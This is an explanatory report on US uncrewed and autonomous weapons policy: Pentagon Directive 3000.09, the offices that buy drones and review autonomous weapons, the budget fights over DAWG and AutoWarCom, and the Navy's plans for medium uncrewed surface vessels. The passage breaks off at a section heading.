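# US uncrewed fleets in the Navy, Army and Air Force, and the institutions meant to keep humans in control of them

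## What uncrewed and autonomous weapons are, and who buys, commands and checks them

The United States armed forces are buying uncrewed systems, which are ships, aircraft and small attack drones with no person aboard, and they plan to buy many more. A person steers some of them from a distance, and software steers others. Autonomous weapons are a separate category. They can choose what to hit once someone has switched them on, whether or not a crew is nearby. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) has had a policy on such weapons since 2012. The current version is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Several offices test the weapons, review their legality and approve or refuse them. It is an open question whether those offices can keep up with the number of machines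 the Pentagon wants.

By late November 2026 the Army had delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones that soldiers launch from aircraft, vehicles or the ground, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. One start-up, Vector, had placed high enough in a Pentagon contest to earn an order for 5,000 drones. By contrast, the office that helps teach Pentagon staff the department's guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) took that count from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

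The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. These findings are a reason to worry about capacity, but they do not prove that weapon reviews fail, because the sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the understaffed office does not itself approve weapons. An order for 5,000 drones also does not mean that all 5,000 are autonomous weapons.

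### Uncrewed and autonomous

Whether a machine has anyone aboard is a separate question from who picks its targets. A remotely piloted drone has nobody aboard, but a pilot elsewhere can watch its camera feed, decide what to attack and release the weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) gives the remotely operated drone as its example of a military drone that need not be an autonomous weapon.

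Conversely, a crewed warship can carry an autonomous weapon, such as a gun that, once sailors switch it on, detects incoming missiles and fires at them without waiting for an order. The directive allows supervised weapons of this kind to defend crewed platforms against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, and exempts them from the senior review (approval by top Pentagon officials) that some other autonomous weapons need.

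An uncrewed ship that crosses an ocean by itself carrying only sensors is highly autonomous, but the directive excludes it, as it does all unarmed platforms, however they navigate. If the Navy puts missiles on that ship, the exclusion no longer applies, and whether the ship counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how the missiles get their targets. If a sailor ashore selects every target, it is still not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even though it sails itself.

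Some autonomous weapons do not use artificial intelligence, as Anews notes. A fixed rule, such as firing at anything that approaches above a certain speed, can be enough to make a weapon autonomous.

### The Pentagon's three categories and the "loop"

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means using force on it.

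An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one whose operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The weapon can fire without anyone's permission, so supervision helps only if the operator notices an error in time.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may automatically find and track possible targets, rank them for the operator, time the shot and home in. Many fire-and-forget missiles are semi-autonomous, including some that lock on after launch, as long as their crews use them in ways that make it likely that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker turns on.

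Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe human control in terms of a loop. A person *in the loop* must approve each engagement, while a person *on the loop* monitors the weapon and can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for operator-supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones.

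The term "specific target group" is imprecise. An operator who selects a group has approved an attack on several vehicles at once, and the weapon may choose which of them to hit. The Pentagon counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the operator's original choice covers attacks that the operator never anticipated.

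US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people assume it does. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no number or minimum. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy and that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. That paper predates the directive's 2023 reissue, but the Congressional Research Service confirmed in March 2026 that US policy still prohibits neither developing nor using such weapons.

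### The same drone in different categories

A weapon's category depends partly on how it is used, not just on what it can do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril. Using Anduril's Lattice software, they can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups under one operator, so on ability alone they could plausibly count as autonomous weapons. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has found a possible target, the operator must decide whether to engage or abort, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

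This is the company's own account, and it is old by the standards of drone software. It does show that an observer can tell little from the hardware, because a unit could move from one category to another by changing its settings or orders while the drone looked the same.

The Pentagon anticipated part of this problem. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes is not exempt from senior review just because it has a semi-autonomous mode, and commanders need new approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in ways that would take it outside its exemption. Both rules depend on developers honestly declaring which modes they intend and on units in the field staying within them.

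In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS raises the broader objection that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The argument has some merit, because if a targeting program proposes a vehicle and an operator accepts within a few seconds, the drone sent out is officially semi-autonomous even though much of the selection happened before the operator looked at the screen.

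### Who buys, who fights and who sets the rules

The military services, such as the Army, Navy and Air Force, recruit and train people and buy equipment, but combatant commands direct wars, using the forces that the services provide. The 11 commands are each responsible for a part of the world or a particular task, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The Secretary of Defense's office sets policy for both the services and the commands, and Congress authorises programmes and provides the money.

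The directive divides responsibility for autonomous weapons the same way. The services must design and test the weapons, arrange legal reviews and certify that operators have been properly trained. Combatant commanders must use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. The under secretary for policy oversees all of this. A drone therefore passes from the people who know how it behaved in tests to the people who decide where to send it, and limits found in testing can prevent harm only if the commander knows about them.

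A few organisations combine the roles of a combatant command and a service. Special Operations Command is a combatant command, but the directive lists its commander beside the service secretaries among those who develop weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom), the four-star headquarters Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is also to have "service-like authorities".

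Accounts differ on how much of this needs Congress. Vincent writes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. In *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig reads existing law as letting the president create the command and notify Congress within 60 days. The firm adds that Congress may still have to act on the budget and buying powers, and that most of the buying appears likely to stay with the services.

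### Requests, appropriations and reconciliation money

Reports of Pentagon spending on drones often mix up different kinds of figure. A budget request is the president's proposal to Congress and provides no money by itself. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and authorises spending, but the money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that lets the Pentagon commit funds. Money can also come through reconciliation, a budget bill that the majority party can pass through the Senate without the other party's votes. Reconciliation has lately supplied large one-time sums for defence outside the yearly appropriations.

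Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) breaks the $1.5 trillion defence request for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, into about $1.14 trillion of ordinary annual funding and $350 billion that the administration wanted through reconciliation. By mid-November Congress had enacted neither part. The Pentagon was running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026, continues the previous year's funding levels and bars new programmes and faster production, so a drone programme due to begin in fiscal 2027 generally could not start, whatever the request contained. By early December the $350 billion appeared to have hit a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

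The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to the split because stopgap laws do not extend reconciliation money and one-time sums give manufacturers no steady signal to expand. It adds that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had obligated (legally committed, usually by contract) only half of the law's money. Greenberg Traurig reports a later Pentagon figure of $148.5 billion out of $152.4 billion by the end of September 2026. Both figures can be correct if the Pentagon signed a great many contracts in the few months before that date.

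The Pentagon launched its Replicator programme in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the programme fell short amid software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays.

### Offices for speed and offices for checking

Replicator's work passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), one of several bodies responsible for getting uncrewed systems into service quickly. Another is the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology. In mid-2026 Hegseth placed both bodies and a counter-drone task force under a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, and AutoWarCom is the next step.

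The bodies that check these weapons are older and more scattered. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a third senior official decide on the autonomous weapons that need senior review. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons under that office's oversight have passed realistic trials, and the general counsel coordinates on legal review. An Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, staffed by members on loan from other offices, advises these officials. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon official described the group as a clearing house for developers unsure whether their system needs review. The Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot easily compare the reviewers' workload with the number of drones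 on order.

Outside the Pentagon, Congress and the GAO can demand answers, and treaty talks could in principle set limits. In November 2026 those talks produced a two-year extension. Nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

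The offices that buy autonomous weapons and the offices that check them overlap in several places. The under secretary for acquisition is one of the three officials who approve an autonomous weapon before fielding. The portfolio manager for unmanned systems reports to the deputy secretary of defense, who can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

Counter-drone weapons are a strong example of this overlap. A Pentagon release from October 2026, which the St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, puts the counter-drone task force and the portfolio manager in charge of coordinating safety reviews. Lawyers generally have 10 days to finish their reviews after receiving the necessary information. An official who refuses a request to use such a weapon must give the task force written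 reasons. The release mentions no such requirement for an official who approves one, so refusing takes more work than approving. The policy covers only counter-drone systems and does not change the law.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no updated text had come to light by 4 December 2026, so the 2023 version remains the public standard.

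### Timeline, 2012 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2012 | The Pentagon issues Directive 3000.09. | Department of Defense |
| 25 January 2023 | The Pentagon reissues the directive in revised form. | Department of Defense |
| 2023 | Replicator begins, with a goal of thousands of systems by August 2025. | Newsmax |
| September 2025 | News reports describe Replicator's shortfall and its transfer to DAWG. | Newsmax |
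| 5 June 2026 | President Trump orders an update of the directive within 90 days. | CSIS |
| Mid-2026 | Hegseth puts uncrewed programmes under one portfolio manager. | Military Times |
| 30 September 2026 | Hegseth announces AutoWarCom. | Military Times |
| 14 October 2026 | The GAO publishes its report on responsible AI at the Pentagon. | KJZZ |
| 21 November 2026 | The Geneva review conference extends talks on autonomous weapons by two years. | Anews |
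| 30 November 2026 | A Pentagon memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for AutoWarCom to begin operating. | Vincent |
| 11 December 2026 | The stopgap funding law expires. | Greenberg Traurig |

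## How the Pentagon funds and commands drones across the services

Between 2023 and 2026 the Pentagon gave the job of getting cheap drones into service to a series of new organisations. Replicator came first, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) absorbed it. A portfolio manager for unmanned systems then took charge of DAWG, and AutoWarCom is supposed to start work by October 2027. Each change has given the officials in charge more authority, and for 2027 they asked Congress for far more money than it had ever given them.

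### Replicator's two-year promise

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a Pentagon program to field thousands of drones within 24 months. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) quoted her as wanting machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". The Pentagon called them "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, and had a war in the Pacific in mind. Three months after the announcement, Bajak still found the funding uncertain and the details vague. The Pentagon later requested $500 million for Replicator for fiscal 2025, according to the military news site Task & Purpose.

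The deadline passed in August 2025 with the programme short of its goal. No official tally of what it had delivered by then has come to light, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The reasons given were software failures, unreliable hardware and slow manufacturing. More money can speed up manufacturing fairly directly, by paying for another production line. It is much less clear that money can fix the software, and ordering more drones before it is fixed would produce more faulty ones.

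Officials insisted in 2023 that humans would always be in control of whatever Replicator bought, but the experts Bajak spoke to expected faster data processing and direct links between machines to reduce people to a supervisory role, especially if the drones flew in swarms. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Replicator's published goal specified a quantity and a date, but did not require the department to keep the officials' verbal assurance about human control.

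### What DAWG does

The Pentagon set up DAWG in 2025 inside Special Operations Command, which can buy equipment faster than the services usually do, according to *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts.

Officials have said little about DAWG's activities. The fullest public description comes from Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, who called the group a "pathfinder" at a budget briefing in April 2026. According to Hurst, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, its staff work alongside companies, test their drones and the software that coordinates groups of them, and tell the companies what to fix. He said the services would carry out many of the resulting programmes themselves. DAWG would then choose and integrate technology that others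 buy in bulk and send to units.

An official told Task & Purpose that DAWG's purpose is to unify the department's efforts to mass-produce uncrewed systems quickly. Public descriptions of DAWG don't give it any responsibility for human control of force. But its choices will affect that control, because the coordinating software determines how many drones one operator directs and what the operator sees before a drone attacks.

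### From $226 million to $54.6 billion

DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as probably the largest one-year increase for any defence office or programme.

The 240-fold comparison exaggerates how fast drone spending would grow, because the 2027 request puts under DAWG much that earlier budgets listed elsewhere. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" oversight of all uncrewed efforts for the first time. A better comparison includes all drone and counter-drone money. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment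 in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The 2027 request is about four and a half times that $16.5 billion total. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar* instead compares the request with what Congress enacted for 2026 and finds that it is roughly three times as large.

News reports used several totals for the 2027 request, and most of the differences come down to what each one includes.

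| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | DAWG's share of the ordinary annual budget request | Breaking Defense |
| $53.6 billion | DAWG's share of the proposed reconciliation bill | Breaking Defense |
| $54.6 billion | The whole DAWG request | Breaking Defense |
| $21 billion | Munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the Air Force's uncrewed combat jets | DefenseScoop |
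| $74 billion to $75 billion | All drone and counter-drone requests together | Inside Unmanned Systems; Bloomberg Government |

Hurst's $53.6 billion and $21 billion add up to $74.6 billion, which explains why some reporters wrote 74 and others 75. How the money would be divided is unclear. Inside Unmanned Systems lists $20.6 billion for counter-drone programmes, $16.9 billion to procure uncrewed systems and $13.5 billion for a logistics network to keep them running. Those items come to $51 billion, which leaves around $23 billion undescribed. The list is also hard to reconcile with Hurst's version, in which $21 billion has to cover uncrewed jets and munitions as well as counter-drone equipment, because it puts nearly that much towards counter-drone programmes alone. The $75 billion is therefore not the price of a drone fleet, since less than a quarter of it is listed by Inside Unmanned Systems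 as buying uncrewed machines.

It is similarly unclear what kind of money DAWG wanted. The budget documents put its $54.6 billion under research and development. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who directs force structure and resources for the Joint Staff, defended this at the April briefing, saying that drones change within weeks, so DAWG would be buying successive small improvements rather than one fixed design. He granted that research money does not typically pay for a large lot of one item. Yet the official who spoke to Task & Purpose said the $53.6 billion would pay for procurement, operations, maintenance, training and sustainment, with procurement heavy in the early years. The distinction affects oversight because a procurement request normally shows Congress how many of an item the Pentagon wants and at what unit price, while a research request need not.

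### The bet on reconciliation

Roughly 98 per cent of DAWG's request depended on a reconciliation bill. Hurst's reasons were that this would give the Pentagon more freedom over when to commit the money, that the increase was meant to be a one-off, and that flexible funds suited fast-changing technology. DAWG would have up to five years to spend the money, but could spend it in two if necessary.

In return, the Pentagon accepted considerable risk. In April, Breaking Defense called the choice a gamble because Democrats might win a chamber of Congress in November and end any prospect of another party-line bill. Even success would have left manufacturers with one surge of orders and no promise of another. The official who spoke to Task & Purpose had a partial answer, which was to buy heavily at first and then taper orders so that factories stayed open without overproducing.

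Funding DAWG through reconciliation would also weaken congressional scrutiny, though less obviously. Each year the armed services committees of both chambers review the Pentagon's plans and attach conditions in the NDAA. Their 2027 bills would authorise $1.15 trillion and omit the $350 billion of reconciliation money, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bills' funding tables would therefore leave out nearly all of DAWG's request. Congress debates reconciliation bills in public, and senators can force many votes on amendments, but DAWG would be one item in a huge package. It would also have five years to spend the money, so it would have less need to explain its purchases to Congress each year. Congress could still write conditions on autonomous weapons into the NDAA without changing the funding, and it has other ways to demand answers.

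### What Congress has approved

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the increase the Pentagon wanted for DAWG in fiscal 2027. The House passed its version of the NDAA on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but that bill provides no money and is not law. A Senate vote to begin debate on its own version failed on 14 July.

The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. After the vote, Adam Smith, the Democrat due to chair the House Armed Services Committee, rejected any defence budget above $1 trillion, as Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats* reports. Republicans still had a few weeks to pass the reconciliation bill alone. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said in November that it was an "open question" whether they had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"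 whether Senate GOP can pass*. By early December, Defense Daily described the effort as apparently at a dead end.

For now, the stopgap law holds the Pentagon to last year's funding levels, so DAWG can presumably spend at a rate of about $226 million a year. If Congress eventually approves only the $1 billion in the ordinary budget, DAWG will still have more than four times its 2026 funding. It would be a large research office rather than the department-wide buyer described in the April request.

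### The portfolio manager for unmanned systems

On 29 April 2026 Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that he would shortly announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. A sub-unified command is a permanent headquarters that draws on several services and works inside a combatant command, as US Forces Korea does inside Indo-Pacific Command. Inside Government Contracts expected the new body to go under Special Operations Command, where DAWG already was. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, was another candidate because it had just set up its own autonomous warfare command to use drones against drug traffickers.

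Hegseth instead created a buying office, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems (DRPM-UxS), in a memo he signed on 29 June and the Pentagon published on 1 July. Its head reports to Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs*, the office controls small and medium-sized drones, most uncrewed boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems, and the software for autonomy and swarming. It shares responsibility for underwater vehicles with the Pentagon's submarine manager. DAWG and Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the defence against drones, became part of the office but kept their own staff. The Defense Innovation Unit became its channel to commercial companies.

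The services kept control of the largest and most expensive uncrewed systems, while the portfolio manager oversees the cheap ones that the Pentagon wants in the greatest numbers. Aircraft above about 1,300 pounds are outside the office's control, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV*. The Air Force therefore keeps the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. The Navy keeps its MQ-25 tanker drone, its Triton surveillance aircraft and the medium uncrewed surface vessel (MUSV), its main planned class of drone ship.

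The manager has broad power within that portfolio. Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) reports that the office decides whether each programme may advance to the next stage of development, and that only Hegseth and Feinberg outrank it on drone purchases. It can order the services, through the comptroller, to move money between programmes. It can also hire people directly and is exempt from the department's hiring freezes.

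The office can also keep a system from reaching the field if it is not ready for production, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. But a drone can have a working factory and a settled design and still give its operator too little time to notice a wrong target. The office's aim is to develop, buy and field autonomous systems faster and at scale, according to the Pentagon release reprinted in Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). No duty over human control of force appears in that aim or in the published accounts of the memo. The manager does set joint technical standards, though, and could use them to require, for example, an abort button on every control screen. It is unknown whether anyone has proposed this.

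Hegseth also requires every part of the department to clear its drone-related plans with the portfolio manager before contacting lawmakers. This keeps Congress from receiving inconsistent accounts of the same drone. It also means that Army or Navy officials with doubts about a drone programme must raise them with the office responsible for speeding it up before they may take them to Congress.

### AutoWarCom and Project Agincourt

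In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed the bigger step of allowing, but not requiring, the Pentagon to create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The proposal is in Section 917 of the committee's defence bill, and congressional staff call the command RASCOM. Hegseth's portfolio manager arrived about three weeks later with many of the same buying powers, and Inside Unmanned Systems raised the possibility that Hegseth meant to make the Senate's command unnecessary. If so, he had changed his mind by 30 September, when he announced AutoWarCom. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he promised it "service-like authorities".

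The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* explains that such authorities would give the command some control over people, money and buying as well as operations. Special Operations Command is the existing model. Hegseth has not said which of these powers AutoWarCom would get or how it would work with the drone programmes each service already runs. He told the services to start phasing in new job specialities for autonomy, so that a soldier or sailor could make a career of it.

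Project Agincourt is the temporary team meant to set up the announced headquarters. Its chief executive, Owen West, is a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. The chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL senior chief, an enlisted rank, who previously led drone development for an elite SEAL unit. Hegseth gave West responsibility for risk, resources and scale, and asked Strasiser to focus on how people use the machines in combat.

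The two report directly to Hegseth, according to Vincent. The Vanguard USA, drawing on Defense One's reporting, says the planning comes from the portfolio manager's office, which answers to Feinberg. Both accounts may be accurate, but they leave unclear who would settle a dispute between the team designing the command and the office that now runs the programmes.

West and Strasiser set their timetable in a one-page memo on 30 November. By 4 December they were to send implementation guidance to the forces and instructions on robotics careers to the services. By 31 December they are to confer with Congress about AutoWarCom's buying and service-like powers, and by 7 January the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander. AutoWarCom should reach "initial operational capability", when it can begin limited work, by 1 October 2027.

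That timetable soon faces political obstacles. A four-star commander needs Senate confirmation, and Democrats will control the Senate by 7 January. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* had already described support for AutoWarCom in the defence bill as tenuous, citing a signal from the head of the House Armed Services Committee. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up funds were to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill as DAWG's.

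West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress passes no legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs a statute, although Greenberg Traurig reads existing law as letting the president create one. A secretary can delegate only powers he already has. Hegseth could probably give a commander much of what he gave the portfolio manager, including decisions on whether programmes advance, but not an appropriation that Congress had refused or a legal power that Congress had reserved for the services. A later secretary could also revoke the delegation with another memo, a practical worry while members of Congress are calling for Hegseth's removal.

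The memo also gave AutoWarCom's approved mission, which is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", to deliver "persistent combat power" and to win "the cost exchange". Winning the cost exchange means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States. The mission as quoted includes no responsibility for human control of force.

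The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would bind AutoWarCom regardless, so an omission from a single sentence should not be given too much weight. A more concrete gap is that the directive assigns design, testing and legal review to the service secretaries and the head of Special Operations Command, but not to AutoWarCom's commander, because nobody had proposed the command when the directive was written in 2023. If AutoWarCom starts developing weapons, the update that Trump ordered, or a later one, will have to make its commander responsible for the same steps.

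### One command or several

Supporters of a single command point first to the pace of change. Whitney told reporters that drones now evolve within weeks, while the Pentagon's usual production takes years. Ukraine created a separate force for uncrewed systems in 2024 and Russia followed in 2025. Congressional staff told reporters that section 917 drew partly on Ukraine's example. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, argues that one command would standardise how all the services use uncrewed systems in combat. Hegseth said civilian leaders can supply urgency, but change lasts only when it is anchored in "military command structures". Replicator offers some support for his argument, since it depended on a deputy secretary who left office before its deadline.

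The comparison with Ukraine has limits because Ukraine is fighting one main enemy along one land front and can try a new drone in battle soon after building it. The United States would need its drones to work from ships in the Pacific as well as with infantry on land, which is a reason to leave more of the work to people who know each setting.

In June the Air & Space Forces Association, which advocates for the Air Force and Space Force, wrote to the Senate committee that AutoWarCom "would greatly complicate the development, acquisition and operational use" of uncrewed systems. The association has an interest in keeping programmes with the Air Force, but its worry is reasonable, because a CCA has to fly in formation with a crewed fighter and the pilots and engineers who understand that problem work for the Air Force. Hegseth in effect partly conceded this when he left the big aircraft and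 the MUSV with the services instead of giving them to the portfolio manager. He has not said whether they would stay with the services under AutoWarCom.

Other critics expect waste. In Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities says a new command would duplicate functions that exist elsewhere, including at the top. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute notes that Hegseth wants 20 per cent fewer four-star officers. The article adds that the Pentagon has considered cutting the number of combatant commands from 11 to eight. Logan also predicts that the command would become a "sales team" for robotics, just as existing commands lobby for their own regions and missions. These critics were all responding to the Senate's version before Hegseth announced his, but their objections apply to both. Logan's concern about lobbying applies more strongly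 to Hegseth's version because it would give the command buying powers like those of a service.

The Pentagon has been discussing a compromise for some time, according to a congressional staffer quoted by Inside Unmanned Systems. A central body would manage drones while the technology is new, then return its functions to the services. This would answer much of the objection about expertise. But it would be hard to get a four-star headquarters to give up money and staff, which combatant commands seldom do voluntarily.

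The debate that matters most for human control is whether the same organisation should both buy and use drones. Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations" so that a unit whose drones fail can get engineers to change them quickly. This also has a safety benefit, because a commander who had bought and tested a weapon should know the limits found in testing.

But that commander would have to judge whether the drone was fit to use after choosing it, defending its budget and promising results with it. The services and Special Operations Command already face a milder version of this conflict. As a safeguard, officials who did not buy the weapon conduct some of the testing and the senior review. Section 917 would give the Senate's proposed command "special test and evaluation authorities". If AutoWarCom asks for the same, lawmakers will need to know whether those powers add to the independent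 tests or replace them.

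## The Navy's uncrewed ships and submarines

The medium uncrewed surface vessel (MUSV), which Hegseth left under the Navy's control, is about the size of a large patrol craft. It launches from a pier rather than from a larger warship and carries sensors or weapons in shipping containers. In September 2026 the Navy had four uncrewed surface vessels in the Indo-Pacific and was aiming for 30 by 2030, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026). On 29 September it ordered 30 MUSVs.

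### What the shipbuilding plan counts

The Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan, published on 11 May 2026, calls for 450 vessels by 2031. Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy’s 30-year shipbuilding plan* divides them into 299 warships, 68 auxiliary ships and 83 uncrewed vessels. Earlier plans mentioned uncrewed vessels, but this is the first to set out how many the Navy wants and when.

Under the plan, the Navy would buy only 47 MUSVs from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2031. The other 36 are fiscal 2026 purchases funded by the 2025 reconciliation law. The yearly figures come from Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Plans 47 MUSV Drone Ships Through 2031 for Indo-Pacific*.

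| Fiscal year | MUSVs bought | MUSVs in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 36 | Not given |
| 2027 | 3 | 39 |
| 2028 | 10 | 49 |
| 2029 | 10 | 59 |
| 2030 | 12 | 71 |
| 2031 | 12 | 83 |
| 2032 | Not given | 95 |

The stock column is a running total of purchases and does not account for construction time. The Navy placed its first order two days before fiscal 2027 began and expects the first deliveries shortly before that year ends, so it will not have 39 MUSVs at sea in 2027. If a vessel takes about a year to build, the Navy would have around 71 in 2031.

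After 2032 the planned number of MUSVs falls to 72, because the Navy assumes that each will last only five years. To keep 72, it would have to buy about 14 a year indefinitely, more than it plans to buy in any year from 2027 to 2031. According to footnotes in the plan, the administration is still reviewing everything after 2031.

The 83 appear to be all MUSVs, although Defense One thought they probably included uncrewed submarines. The 36 and 47 MUSVs add up to 83, and Naval Technology puts MUSVs at more than 18 per cent of the combined fleet in 2031, which matches 83 out of 450. *U.S. Navy Unveils $65.8 Billion Shipbuilding Push to Launch Trump’s ‘Golden Fleet’* (Schuler, 2026) gives a third total of 63 uncrewed platforms over five years, which covers the 47 MUSVs and 16 submarines but not the vessels bought in 2026.

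### What one vessel costs

The plan sets aside $3.11 billion for the 47 vessels, or about $66 million each. The 30 vessels ordered in September cost an average of $40 million. At an April hearing, Rebecca Gassler, who then oversaw the Navy's purchases of uncrewed systems, told senators that the Navy would spend about $6.2 billion on roughly 70 MUSVs, or nearly $89 million each (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026).

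The highest figure includes the cost of running the vessels. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, who sets the requirements for surface ships, conceded at the hearing that $6 billion for 70 vessels would not necessarily be good value if it covered only buying them. The reason for the gap between $40 million and $66 million is less clear. Containers of sensors or missiles are a separate expense. Trinque mentioned $1.5 billion for them, some of which will go to frigates and other ships.

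Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute doubts that the Navy has budgeted enough to maintain the larger fleet. He told Defense One that the plan would enlarge the fleet by about 100 ships, or a third, while maintenance spending appears to rise only with inflation. If he is right, the Navy will have to retire or lay up some ships to pay for maintaining the rest.

The Navy will pay for the first 30 vessels with about $1.2 billion of the $1.95 billion in procurement money that Gassler said it had received from the 2025 reconciliation law, so they do not depend on the stalled 2027 budget. The next three, for which the Navy requested $171 million in fiscal 2027, still need an appropriation.

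Counting drones as ships also makes the size of the Navy harder to judge. Congress adopted its 355-ship goal about ten years ago, before uncrewed vessels mattered much. An aircraft carrier that lasts 50 years is not equivalent to a drone that lasts five. Senator Tim Kaine told Trinque that without a better measure, senators would keep pressing for the ships built in their own states. Trinque said the Navy was working on a measure of combat power and was "struggling with that".

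### Changes of plan since 2020

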